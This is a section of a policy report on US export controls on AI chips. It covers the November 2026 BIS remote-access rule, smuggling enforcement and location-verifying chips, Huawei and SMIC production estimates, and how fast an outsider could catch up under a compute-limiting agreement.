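BIS issued a rule on remote access on 16 November 2026, which took effect three days later. Anyone who exports or transfers advanced AI chips abroad now needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

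Significant means a total processing performance of more than 12,000,000. At about 15,800 for each H100, the limit is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips.

At a typical efficiency of 40%, 760 H100s would need about two years to train a model on the scale of GPT-4, and leading training runs use over a hundred times as many chips. The threshold is therefore low enough to prevent frontier training at any one data centre, while still allowing Chinese companies to run small projects.

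Operators can't avoid the limit just by dividing chips between buildings. Morrison Foerster explains that the rule adds together data centres whose networks share work and copy data as a unified whole. The rule also covers chips bought for a permitted purpose and later used for Chinese customers. Data centres that were already serving such customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

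The rule has an exception for American-owned buyers in Singapore and the other four listed countries. According to AsiaOne, its limit on serving Chinese customers also does not apply to systems that online retailers and social media companies use, because the Commerce Department thinks these systems pose less of a threat. The rule controls chips that companies send or transfer abroad, so it appears not to cover a Chinese company that rents chips inside the United States.

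### Whether anyone can enforce it

The exemption for retailers and social media will be difficult to police. Alibaba is an online retailer and ByteDance owns TikTok, but both also develop frontier AI models. Chips used to recommend videos can also train a language model, and inspectors have no easy way to tell how the chips are being used.

Sellers are responsible only for what they know, although the rule also expects them to investigate who owns their customers. A company with an office in Singapore and a hidden parent in Shenzhen might pass that check. The threat of future export restrictions also has less effect on a data centre that already has all the chips it needs than on one that wants next year's chips. Wiley notes that BIS has narrowed but not abandoned its old position on remote access, so the rule still controls the chips rather than banning the service.

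BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". BIS will have to interpret and enforce a policy that other departments imposed on it, while they are publicly arguing about China.

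Even so, the rule had effects before anyone enforced it. Nvidia's sellers reportedly told companies that rent out AI chips that they would get no more if any of their capacity went to Chinese firms (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*). SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled after the rule, and reports that Nvidia told its partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries and that banks suspended related loans (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026, *SemiAnalysis*). Suppliers and lenders are avoiding Chinese customers because they could lose access to American chips if they make a mistake, which is a stronger deterrent than a small bureau could provide by itself.

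Chinese developers will probably adapt. SemiAnalysis expects them to train models at home and run them on chips abroad. Running a model is easier to divide among small, unconnected data centres than training one, so this plan would fit under the 760-chip limit. It would also free chips in China for training, undoing part of the rule's effect.

The best clue to how much remote access matters comes from Moonshot, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026) cites unnamed sources who say Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to Nvidia chips abroad. If that is true, the coalition could slow a leading Chinese developer considerably by cutting off remote access, even without intercepting any smuggled chips. But this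 is one company's expectation, and Moonshot could still find other chips. A US crackdown on distillation also began around the same time, so it will be hard to tell how much of any slowdown the chip rule caused.

### More inspectors and better customer checks

CNAS, which calls BIS under-resourced, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had probably made $140 million in profit from three reported cases, while the bureau spent $55 million a year enforcing export controls. CNAS urged Congress to raise the bureau's total budget from $191 million to the $313 million the White House had requested. The extra $122 million is about 5% of the value of the servers in the Supermicro case, so preventing even one diversion on that scale would justify the increase.

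Hiring more inspectors would not catch all smuggling. Allen's testimony describes smugglers who copied the serial numbers of servers they had already sent to China onto other machines before an inspection. Officials inspected a Megaspeed site in June 2025 but did not establish where the missing chips were. Inspections would work better if inspectors knew which chips a site should contain, so CNAS wants owners to notify BIS whenever restricted chips change hands. This would in effect create the registry that Belfield proposes as the first step of a chip agreement.

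CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* proposes that the government intervene earlier by certifying chip distributors, requiring them to use approved shipping companies, and replacing paper shipping documents with digital ones that are harder to forge. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* suggests requiring sellers to verify their customers' identity, as banks do. These checks would put most of the work on companies that profit from the chips. They would do less to stop insiders, and prosecutors in the Supermicro case accuse the seller's own employees.

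Informants may be a cheaper way to catch insiders. CNAS proposes rewards modelled on the US Securities and Exchange Commission's programme, which pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties their information leads to. That programme has helped collect at least $7 billion since 2011. A whistleblower also exposed Toshiba Machine's sale to the Soviet Union.

### Chips that report their location

A chip can prove roughly where it is by answering a message quickly. A trusted server sends it a random number, and the chip signs the number with a key that only it holds and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply takes *t* milliseconds, the chip can be at most 150 × *t* kilometres from the server, since the message has to travel both ways.

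If a server in Singapore requires an answer within 5 milliseconds, a chip that passes must be within 750 kilometres, a range that includes most data centres in peninsular Malaysia. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would need at least 17 milliseconds. A smuggler can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but can't make it seem closer without stealing the chip's key or arranging for another device to answer with it. The method is less useful near China's borders. Hanoi is only about 150 kilometres from China, which changes the response time by around a millisecond, and ordinary network delays could hide that difference.

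Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had privately demonstrated software that estimates a chip's location from reply times and other data. The software would come first to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and customers could choose whether to install it. The demonstration suggests that the method can work on existing hardware, but it doesn't show how well the software resists tampering by a smuggler who has the chip. A smuggler would also choose not to install optional software, so CNAS would make regular proof of location a condition of the export licence. The Chip Security Act, still before Congress, could also make location checks compulsory.

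The direct cost is probably small, because the checks need only software, some servers and very little of the chip's time. Scott Alexander guessed that location reporting and outside audits together would cost about 1% as much as training. Investigating false alarms could cost more. A chip might fail to respond because it is in China, or because its owner has disconnected it for security or repairs. Someone would still have to visit the site, but they could start with a short list of unresponsive chips instead of every data centre in Southeast Asia.

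Buyers worry that software reporting a chip's location might also report what the chip is doing, or let someone turn it off. Nvidia's chief security officer wrote in August 2025 that built-in kill switches would be a gift to hackers. A location check doesn't need a kill switch, but buyers may not believe the seller has left one out. Beijing, which has already challenged Nvidia over the H20, can cite this suspicion when it urges companies to buy Chinese chips. The objection would weaken if independent experts could inspect the software and if the coalition's own members used the same checks at home.

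Location checks would help only with smuggling. A chip that is verifiably in Malaysia can still be training a model for a company in Beijing. To control rented computing power, the coalition would need to know who the customer is and perhaps what they are running, which is much more intrusive than checking a chip's location.

### Leaked and rented computing power as a share of China's total

Epoch AI's figures imply that China had obtained about 1.2 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 through legal imports and its own production. Adding the central estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents brings the total to nearly 1.9 million, about 35% of it smuggled. The table also adds two illustrative amounts of rented computing power, because nobody has measured the actual amount. The smaller is close to what Megaspeed alone could have supplied from the 86,000 chips that Nvidia found, if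 they were mostly recent models.

| Smuggled (H100-equivalents) | Smuggled share, if nothing rented | Smuggled and rented share, if 200,000 rented | Smuggled and rented share, if 1 million rented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 290,000 | 19% | 29% | 52% |
| 660,000 | 35% | 42% | 58% |
| 1.6 million | 57% | 60% | 68% |

Leakage can supply a large share of China's total but only a small share of what China would have with full access, and the second share matters for whether China would join the coalition. If China would have bought a fifth of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide without controls, or 4 million, smuggling at the central estimate would have given it about 17% of full access. Smuggling plus a million rented would have given it about 42%. That difference could decide whether an outsider accepts the coalition's terms, and it depends mostly on renting, which the coalition can control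 more easily than smuggling.

The leaked shares in the table may be too low, because Huawei's chips presumably count as Chinese production even when TSMC made the dies inside them. If Huawei had used half of its reported stock of dies by the end of 2025, up to 400,000 of the 1.2 million H100-equivalents counted as Chinese production would have been leakage. With smuggling at the central estimate and nothing rented, the leaked share would rise from 35% to as much as 57%.

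## China's own chips

A country that refuses the coalition's limits can make its own chips as well as smuggle them in. Huawei designs the Ascend chips that provide most of China's AI computing power, and SMIC now makes most of the processors for them. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce the equivalent of 880,000 H100s in 2026. That is more than its central estimate of the total smuggled into China by the end of 2025, but less than 4% of what Nvidia will produce this year.

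### From wafers to computing power

Analysts usually estimate China's chip output by multiplying the number of wafers a foundry can process, the number of working chips it gets from each wafer, and the performance of each chip. They then check whether China has enough memory to finish that many chips.

*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) forecast that SMIC's most advanced lines would handle about 60,000 wafers a month in 2026. In its baseline, Ascend chips take up at most 20,000 of those, or 240,000 wafers a year.

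The number of working chips per wafer depends heavily on size, because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. If defects fall at random, the share of dies that work is

yield = e^(−*D* × *A*)

where *A* is the area of the die and *D* is the average number of defects per square millimetre. Epoch AI gives the example of a Huawei phone processor of 137 square millimetres with an assumed yield of 70%, which makes *D* about 0.0026. Huawei's current AI chip, the Ascend 950, has two dies of about 400 square millimetres each. At the same defect rate, only 35% of them would work. A wafer has room for about 143 dies of that size, so it would give roughly 50 good ones, enough for 25 chips.

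At that rate, 240,000 wafers would make 6 million chips. If a fifth failed in packaging, 4.8 million would be left. The Ascend 950 has about half the H100's arithmetic speed, so SMIC's wafers could supply about 2.4 million H100-equivalents.

Memory supply limits China to far fewer finished chips. Epoch AI estimates that China's two producers of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), CXMT and the much smaller XMC, can supply enough for about 240,000 Ascend 950s in 2026, or 120,000 H100-equivalents. On these figures, SMIC could make twenty times as many processors as China has HBM for. Even if the yield were half the assumed 70%, SMIC would still produce far more working dies than the memory could support.

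Production is also slow. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* cites JP Morgan's estimate that SMIC takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a finished Ascend chip, while TSMC takes about three months for similar chips. At that pace, new capacity that SMIC opens in the summer produces no finished chips until the following year.

### Where Huawei finds its memory

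Huawei will make far more than 240,000 chips this year because it has other sources of memory. Epoch AI's central estimate has four parts.

| Memory | Chip | Number in 2026 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower memory, probably from CXMT | Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Stockpiled foreign HBM, stretched by HBM smuggled in 2025 | Ascend 910C | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Chinese HBM | Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | 120,000 |
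| HBM smuggled in 2026 | Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

The 950PR probably uses memory similar to that in phones and laptops. This slower memory does little harm when a model reads a long prompt, because the chip does a lot of arithmetic for each piece of data it fetches. It slows the model down when writing an answer, because the chip has to fetch the model's weights again and again. Huawei therefore sells the 950PR for reading prompts and saves its scarce HBM for the 950DT, which it planned to release in the last quarter of 2026.

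The older 910C depends on foreign memory. Patel and colleagues estimate that Chinese companies obtained 13 million HBM stacks from abroad, mostly from Samsung and mostly before the American ban took effect at the end of 2024. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share this year. Only a third of Huawei's 2026 chips use stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory, but they provide about 43% of the total computing power because the 910C is faster than the 950.

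In September 2025, Patel and colleagues predicted that without more foreign memory Huawei's output would fall to 250,000–300,000 chips in 2026. They were nearly right about Chinese HBM, but Huawei's output now looks about five times higher than they predicted. Huawei still had some foreign memory, and it designed a chip around memory that Patel and colleagues had considered unsuitable for leading models. Such forecasts can fail if they assume that a company will keep making the same product when it runs out of a part.

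CXMT is trying to fill the gap. *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) cites Reuters' sources as saying in late October that the company would begin limited production of HBM3E, an advanced type of HBM, within two months. Only 20–30% of its chips worked, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix, and in tests they performed more like HBM3, the previous generation. CXMT had sent samples to several Chinese designers, which shows that it can make the memory but not that it can make enough of it.

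If CXMT raised its yield from 25% to 70%, it would get nearly three times as much memory from the same wafers. It is also adding capacity, and Epoch AI uses a SemiAnalysis forecast in which that grows from 5,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a year later and 100,000 by the end of 2028. Even then, Huawei could make only around a million H100-equivalents in 2028 from Chinese HBM alone, slightly more than it is making this year from all sources. So CXMT may need two years just to replace what Huawei now gets from stockpiles, smugglers and slower memory.

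The shortage has raised prices. Popa reports that HBM from unofficial channels can cost several times the normal price, and that Huawei, Cambricon and two other Chinese designers raised their AI chip prices by 20–50% in September.

### How far SMIC has got without EUV

SMIC has made progress with older lithography machines. Its newest process, N+3, is in volume production and is used to make the processor in a recent Huawei phone. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, found that N+3's finest wires repeat every 32.5 nanometres, closer together than the 36 nanometres in Intel's latest laptop chips. They call this comparison cherry-picked, because a chip's density also depends on other features. Overall, N+3 is about as dense as TSMC's N6, an improved version of TSMC's 7-nanometre process. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* also found it significantly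 less dense than the leading 5-nanometre processes.

Epoch AI estimates that SMIC's N+3 process fits 113 million transistors per square millimetre, while the TSMC process used for Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits 224 million. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep this twofold advantage through 2030, since both foundries are improving.

A phone processor is also much easier to make than an AI chip, because it is small. The 910C has two dies of about 665 square millimetres each. Only 18% of these dies would work by the yield formula above, so a wafer would give about 7 chips, or nearly 6 H100-equivalents. The same wafer would give 25 of the smaller Ascend 950s, or nearly 13 H100-equivalents. This probably explains why Huawei's 2026 chip is slower than its 2025 one. Huawei could use large dies while it had a stock of TSMC-made processors, but SMIC's yields make smaller dies a better use of a wafer.

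Eric Xu, then Huawei's chairman, set out ambitious plans for three years of Ascend chips in *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (2025), and each of the next two generations is supposed to double performance. SMIC's processes will become only about 20% denser over that period, so Epoch AI thinks most of the gain must come from putting more silicon into each package. In September 2026 Huawei said the Ascend 960DT would be ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters early, according to *China's chip push gains momentum* (Ma 2026) in the state-run *Global Times*. Launching early gets Huawei a better chip sooner but doesn't increase the amount of memory CXMT can supply for it.

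Huawei's longer-term plan is LogicFolding, which stacks one layer of processor circuits on another. The company already uses it for part of a phone chip but won't use it in an Ascend chip until 2030. At the defect rate in Epoch AI's example, about half the stacks made from two phone-sized dies would work, but only about 1% of those made from two 800-square-millimetre dies would. Heat is another problem, because an AI chip uses hundreds of watts, while a phone chip uses around 10.

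### Machines in stock and machines on the way

Chinese factories can keep expanding for a while with foreign machines they have already bought. Patel and colleagues report that CXMT stockpiled years' worth of tools in 2024 because it expected the United States to add it to the Entity List, which had still not happened by September 2025. When the United States tightened its rules, Japan and the Netherlands often took six months to match them, or never did, and Chinese companies placed rush orders in the meantime. Huawei's spending on chipmaking equipment went from almost nothing in 2022 to $7.3 billion in 2024, which made it the world's fourth-largest buyer.

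In July 2026, The Information reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had started making immersion DUV machines and would deliver the first to SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT that year. ASML's share price fell more than 7% in a day on the news. ChinaTechNews' *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) described the news as an embarrassment for the AI Futures Project, which had predicted in June that China would not make such machines on a commercial scale until the mid-2030s.

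The prediction may still prove right. *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) describes a move towards "limited commercial deployment", and *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) puts planned output at five machines a year, compared with ASML's 130. Five a year would add less than 1.5% annually to China's stock of about 350 foreign immersion scanners, even if each was as fast and precise as ASML's. The first machines matter more because they let Chinese engineers learn in a working factory.

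EUV is at an earlier stage. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen that included former ASML engineers had built a prototype that could generate EUV light. The government wanted working chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. As of August 2026, the prototype had made no chips, according to James. To matter for AI, the machine would have to print patterns accurately thousands of times a day without breaking down, and then be built in large numbers.

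### Huawei's output against Nvidia's

Anthropic's paper on 2028 argues that controls are working and cites an analysis in which Huawei produces 4% of Nvidia's total processing performance in 2026 and 2% in 2027. These figures match those in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, published in December 2025 by Chris McGuire, the former White House official who defended the controls against Mallaby.

McGuire multiplied the number of chips each company would make by their advertised total processing performance. For Huawei he assumed a million chips in 2026 and two million in 2027, then doubled both figures to get a high case. For Nvidia he assumed 6.75 million in 2026 and about 10 million in 2027. The 4% and 2% come from the high case. His median case gives less than 3% and 1%, so Anthropic used the figures less favourable to its own argument.

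| Estimate | Huawei's chips in 2026 | Share of Nvidia's 2026 output | Later share |
|---|---|---|---|
| McGuire, median case | 1 million | Under 3% | 1% in 2027 |
| McGuire, high case | 2 million | 4% | 2% in 2027 |
| Epoch AI, all memory | 1.5 million | Under 4% | Not given |
| Epoch AI, Chinese HBM only | 240,000 | 0.5% | 1% in 2028 |
| Patel and colleagues, Chinese HBM only | 250,000–300,000 | 1% | Not given |
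| Patel and colleagues, unlimited memory | Over 5 million | 17% | Not given |

Patel and colleagues did not compare the two companies in this way, so the shares given for them use Epoch AI's figure of 23 million H100-equivalents for Nvidia. Epoch AI's estimate and McGuire's high case agree partly by chance, because McGuire assumed more chips for both companies.

Most of the spread in the estimates comes from assumptions about memory. In the estimates by Patel and colleagues, removing the memory limit increases output almost twentyfold, while McGuire's two cases differ by only a factor of two. SMIC's yield hardly matters until the memory supply improves, but CXMT's yield could change the output of HBM-based chips by a factor of nearly three.

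Chip quality makes a smaller difference this year. McGuire notes that DeepSeek's researchers found the 910C to be about 60% as good as an H100, although its rated speed is 80% as high. If that applied to all of Huawei's chips, its real share would be a quarter lower than the table suggests. But Epoch AI puts Huawei's share in 2028 at 3.2% when measured by how fast its chips can move data to and from memory, compared with 1% when measured by arithmetic speed. Memory speed often matters more for running models. Nvidia's chips are improving so quickly that by 2028 their quality will account for nearly as much of the gap as memory does.

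The investment research firm Bernstein is much more optimistic about China. Forkast reports that the firm expects Chinese companies to supply 55% of the country's AI chips by 2027, up from 17% in 2023, and to have more than enough capacity for domestic demand by 2028. Some of the disagreement arises only because Bernstein compares output with Chinese demand rather than with Nvidia's sales. McGuire reports that American cloud companies invest about seven times as much in AI data centres as Chinese ones. But if Chinese demand were a seventh of America's, it would still be several times the output that McGuire or Epoch AI expects. Bernstein must therefore be assuming much more production, much weaker demand, or both.

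These comparisons leave out designers other than Huawei and Nvidia. Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* reports the plans of Huawei's best-known Chinese competitor, but Cambricon needs the same scarce memory and foundry capacity as Huawei. McGuire estimates that Google's chips alone equaled about a third of Nvidia's computing power in 2025. Including all designers would probably reduce China's share.

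A small share can still be a lot of computing power. If Huawei used a tenth of its 2026 chips to train one model for three months, at 30% of their rated speed, the training run would use about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times Belfield's estimate for GPT-4. The 4% figure is reassuring for a coalition that wants to stay ahead, but a coalition that wants to prevent anyone from training a dangerous model needs to know how much compute such a model takes, which doesn't depend on Nvidia's output.

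### Models trained on Chinese chips

Huawei has already trained large models on its own chips. In 2025 its researchers described training Pangu Ultra, a model with 135 billion weights, on 13.2 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) using 8,192 Ascend chips. By the common rule of thumb of six FLOP per weight per token, this took about 10²⁵ FLOP, half the estimate for GPT-4. The speech-recognition company iFlytek says it trains its Spark models on Huawei chips, and the state-owned China Telecom said in 2024 that it had trained a model with a trillion weights on Chinese hardware. All three had unusually strong reasons to avoid Nvidia, because Huawei and iFlytek are on the Entity List and China Telecom answers to the government.

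The best-known claim is about GLM-5, which Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, released in February 2026. Several articles said Zhipu had trained it entirely on Huawei chips. Zhipu's announcement said only that the finished model could run on chips from Huawei, Cambricon, Moore Threads and four other Chinese companies, which is much easier than training it on them.

The claim is plausible but unproven. GLM-5 uses 40 billion of its weights for each token and learned from 28.5 trillion tokens, so training took roughly 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Ten thousand 910Cs running at 30% of their rated speed could do that in about five weeks. Zhipu also had a reason to use Huawei chips, since the US put it on the Entity List in January 2025. But a month before GLM-5 came out, the company advertised that it had trained a much smaller image generator entirely on Huawei chips. It would probably have said the same of its flagship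 model if it could.

DeepSeek's experience is better evidence of the difficulties. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei engineers. It then went back to Nvidia chips. Patel and colleagues say the attempt delayed DeepSeek's next model.

Much of the trouble is software. Programs for Nvidia's chips rely on CUDA, a set of tools that developers have been testing and improving for nearly twenty years. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, dates from 2018 and is much less mature. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable. Huawei has published many of CANN's components so that outside developers can fix them, and the Ascend 950 supports the style of programming that CUDA uses. As more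 companies have to use Ascend chips, they will find more of the faults. Epoch AI thinks this could eventually make CANN competitive, but it also thinks Chinese developers still prefer Nvidia's chips when they can get them.

Hardware faults become more serious as a cluster grows. If each chip failed once in five years on average, a cluster of 10,000 would have a failure every four or five hours, and the developer might have to restart from the last saved copy of the model each time. If chips failed twice as often, there would be a failure about every two hours. McGuire says that Ascend chips are known to be substantially less reliable than Nvidia's, though he gives no failure rate.

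Huawei also needs more chips than Nvidia for the same job, so it has to connect more of them. Its new SuperPoD is supposed to link 8,192 chips, while Nvidia's standard system links 72. Every chip in Nvidia's system can communicate with every other at full speed, but messages between distant chips in Huawei's share connections and may have to wait. Developers must therefore arrange the work so that most messages travel between nearby chips. The SuperPoD could still be very useful for models that suit this arrangement, but Huawei hasn't published the measurements needed to judge it.

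### Whether controls speeded China up

Nvidia's Jensen Huang called the export controls a failure in May 2025, arguing that they had pushed Chinese companies to develop their own chips. Huang has an interest in selling to China, where by his account Nvidia's market share later fell to zero. But the argument makes sense. If a company can't buy foreign chips, it will pay more for domestic ones, and the extra money and experience help the domestic supplier improve.

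Beijing was trying to build a chip industry long before the controls of October 2022. It set up a national investment fund for chips in 2014 with about 139 billion yuan, and named chips as a priority in its Made in China 2025 plan the following year. A second fund raised about 204 billion yuan in 2019. SMIC was shipping 7-nanometre chips by the summer of 2022. Anthropic cites this history as a reason to doubt that the controls caused China's drive for self-sufficiency.

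The effort did grow afterwards. A third fund raised 344 billion yuan in 2024, 69% more than the second, which was 47% larger than the first. Huawei became one of the world's biggest buyers of chipmaking equipment. But the years before 2022 are a poor baseline, because the United States had already begun restricting Chinese companies. It put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019 and cut the company off from TSMC in 2020, so even the second fund may partly have been a response to American pressure.

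HBM is some of the clearest evidence for Huang's view. CXMT is about to start selling it, but most of the chips it makes fail testing, and those that pass perform like an older generation and will probably cost more than the foreign equivalent. Few customers would want them if they could buy from SK Hynix. The ban has given CXMT buyers whose purchases will fund it while it learns to make better memory.

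CXMT's earlier growth suggests the opposite. It became the world's fourth-largest maker of working memory while it could still buy most foreign tools, hire engineers from foreign competitors and learn from the American and Japanese companies that supplied its machines. Patel and colleagues think that tighter controls would have slowed it down. China remains furthest behind in lithography, where the restrictions are oldest and strictest, although lithography is also the hardest technology to copy and China might have lagged anyway.

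Controls can speed up Chinese production and still leave China with less computing power. McGuire considers what would happen if Nvidia sold China three million H200s in 2026. Those chips would provide at least as much computing power as three million H100s, more than three times Huawei's output this year. So even if all of Huawei's output were due to the controls, it would give China less computing power in 2026 than imports on that scale. Beijing has since limited H200 purchases itself, but it might not have if Washington had never shown that it could cut off the supply.

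Chip factories outlast imported chips, so a policy that reduces China's computing power in 2026 might increase it in 2035. Relaxing the controls now might not prevent that. Industry observers quoted in *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma 2026), also in *Global Times*, say the shift to Chinese chips is irreversible whether Washington tightens its rules or loosens them. State media have an incentive to say so, but companies that have lost a foreign supplier once are unlikely to depend on it completely again.

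Nobody can observe how China's chip industry would have developed without export controls. China might have spent less on chips, or it might have spent just as much and made faster progress with Dutch machines and Korean memory. Its electric car industry came to lead the world without facing a comparable foreign embargo, which shows that Beijing's industrial policy can succeed without one. But Chinese carmakers could buy foreign machinery and didn't have to reproduce anything like an EUV machine, so their success is weak evidence of how fast chipmaking would have advanced.

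## How long the leverage lasts

The coalition's leverage lasts until an outsider no longer needs more of the coalition's chips to build the system the coalition wants to forbid. That point comes sooner if the outsider has already bought, smuggled or made chips, or if better training methods let it do more with each chip.

Researchers define effective compute as the amount of calculation multiplied by the improvement in methods. A developer that doubles its chips and learns to train the same model with half the FLOP has four times as much effective compute.

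### The catch-up formula

Suppose the coalition halts when it has *R* times as much effective compute as an outsider, and the outsider's grows *g*-fold each year. After *t* years the outsider has *g*^*t* times what it started with, so it catches up when *g*^*t* = *R*. That gives

*t* = ln *R* / ln *g*

With a tenfold disadvantage, the outsider catches up about 1.7 years into the halt if *g* is 4, and 3.3 years into it if *g* is 2.

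A bigger lead extends the leverage only slightly. At *g* = 4, doubling the advantage from 10 to 20 adds six months, and the coalition would need a hundredfold advantage to double the original 1.7 years. Cutting the outsider's growth from fourfold to twofold would also double it.

*R* should compare the largest training runs that the two sides could carry out, which may be closer in size than their total stocks of chips. American chips are split among several rival companies, which also use them to serve hundreds of millions of users. A government trying to catch up quickly could take chips from its companies and put them all into one project. If the outsider devoted five times as large a share of its chips to one run as the coalition did, a tenfold advantage would shrink to twofold, and at *g* = 4 the outsider would catch up in six months.

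If the coalition slows down instead of halting, and its own effective compute grows *s*-fold a year, the time becomes ln *R* / (ln *g* − ln *s*). With *R* = 10 and *g* = 4, that is 3.3 years if the coalition's effective compute doubles each year and eight years if it triples. But during those eight years, both the coalition and the outsider would keep getting closer to whatever the coalition was afraid of building.

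### A fixed ceiling

Some of the proposals set a ceiling in FLOP. The highest is Aguirre's limit of 10²⁷ FLOP. Suppose an outsider wants to complete a run of that size in 100 days, using chips that perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, about the speed of an H100, and keeping them busy 40% of the time. In 100 days (8.64 million seconds), each chip performs about 3.5 × 10²¹ operations, so the run needs

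10²⁷ ÷ (3.5 × 10²¹) ≈ 290,000 chips.

If methods improve threefold a year, the outsider can get the same capability from a third as many chips after one year and a ninth as many after two. For the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP proposed by Scher and colleagues, the chip counts are a thousand times smaller.

| Years of threefold improvement | Chips for a capability that first took 10²⁷ FLOP | Chips for a capability that first took 10²⁴ FLOP |
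|---|---|---|
| 0 | 290,000 | 290 |
| 1 | 96,000 | 96 |
| 2 | 32,000 | 32 |
| 3 | 11,000 | 11 |

In principle, China could reach even the first number, which is about 15% of the nearly 1.9 million H100-equivalents it had obtained by the end of 2025, if smuggling was close to Epoch AI's central estimate. Those chips belong to many companies and are of several types, so gathering them would be slow and disruptive. An outsider could also use fewer chips for longer, since a run lasting a year instead of 100 days would need only about 79,000.

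The chips don't have to be in one place either. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider a training run on 100,000 H100s spread over twenty data centres, with 5,000 in each. They expect this to become possible at an acceptable cost. Even if it made the run 30% more expensive, a state determined to break an agreement could easily pay for it. Google has already trained its Gemini models across several data centres, though with very fast connections between them.

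The lower limit shows why some agreements have to cover chips that are already installed. A cluster of 290 chips would fill a few dozen servers. China's existing stock could carry out thousands of runs of that size at once, so a ban on new sales would not stop it from exceeding the limit. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, so old chips would still matter even if newly made ones soon outnumbered them. They also doubt that governments could rely on owners to declare their chips, since the United States and China would each assume that the other was hiding some.

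The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would let people keep 16 H100s unmonitored. At 40% use, those chips would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, then after two years the same chips could produce the same capability in about 200 days. Scher and colleagues conclude that inspectors would have to lower the monitoring threshold by two-thirds each year, until it covered ordinary home computers.

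Anyone can already download the weights of some models above the limit, and chip controls cannot undo their release. Scher and colleagues estimate that two of these models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, took about 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, respectively.

The coalition's lead doesn't affect how long an outsider takes to reach a fixed ceiling. At *g* = 4, an outsider with a hundredth of the effective compute it needs for the forbidden capability will get there in 3.3 years. If the coalition spends two of those years negotiating, it has 1.3 years left. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which drafted the treaty, warns that an agreement becomes harder to enforce the longer governments wait, because algorithms and hardware keep improving.

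Installed chips wear out, which helps the coalition a little. But if every year an outsider got no new chips, lost a quarter of its stock, and made its methods three times as efficient, its effective compute would still more than double annually.

### How fast methods improve

The threefold rate in these examples comes from research on models released between 2012 and 2023, and is close to the eight-month halving time that Egan cited. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares it with two similar figures, Amodei's guess of about fourfold and an estimate of about threefold based on the falling price of using AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold.

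Several newer estimates are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares models' scores on many tests with the compute used to train them, and finds that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. The estimate ranges from no reduction to a fiftyfold one, depending on the model family used to estimate how much extra compute helps.

Aaron Scher, the draft treaty's lead author, used a simpler method in *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*. For each of several scores on a standard set of tests, Scher found the models that had reached that score with less compute than any earlier model, and measured how quickly the compute needed fell between 2023 and 2025. The median decline was sixteenfold a year, and a weighted average was nearly sixtyfold. For example, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after its Qwen2.5-72B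 and did better with about a tenth of the training compute, a pace of roughly fortyfold a year.

In the comments, Rohin Shah objected that the method was unreliable because its results for different scores ranged from about twofold to nearly thirty-thousandfold. Training methods also look better than they are because developers increasingly tailor their models to the tests, and because newer models do more of their reasoning after training, before they answer. Even so, Shah thought threefold was too low. Scher's overall guess is twentyfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 200-fold.

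Scher measured catch-up, meaning how quickly others can cheaply reproduce what a leader has already done. Catch-up is easier than advancing the frontier because followers know that the goal is possible, often know roughly how the leader reached it, and can train on the leader's outputs. An outsider chasing a halted coalition would have these advantages until it caught up, and would then have to advance the frontier without them.

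Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews the evidence and puts the figure at about tenfold a year, with an 80% range from 2 to 50. It suggests the figure might be so high, even without many brilliant new algorithms, because training data has improved, including data that other models generate, and because some methods save more compute in larger training runs.

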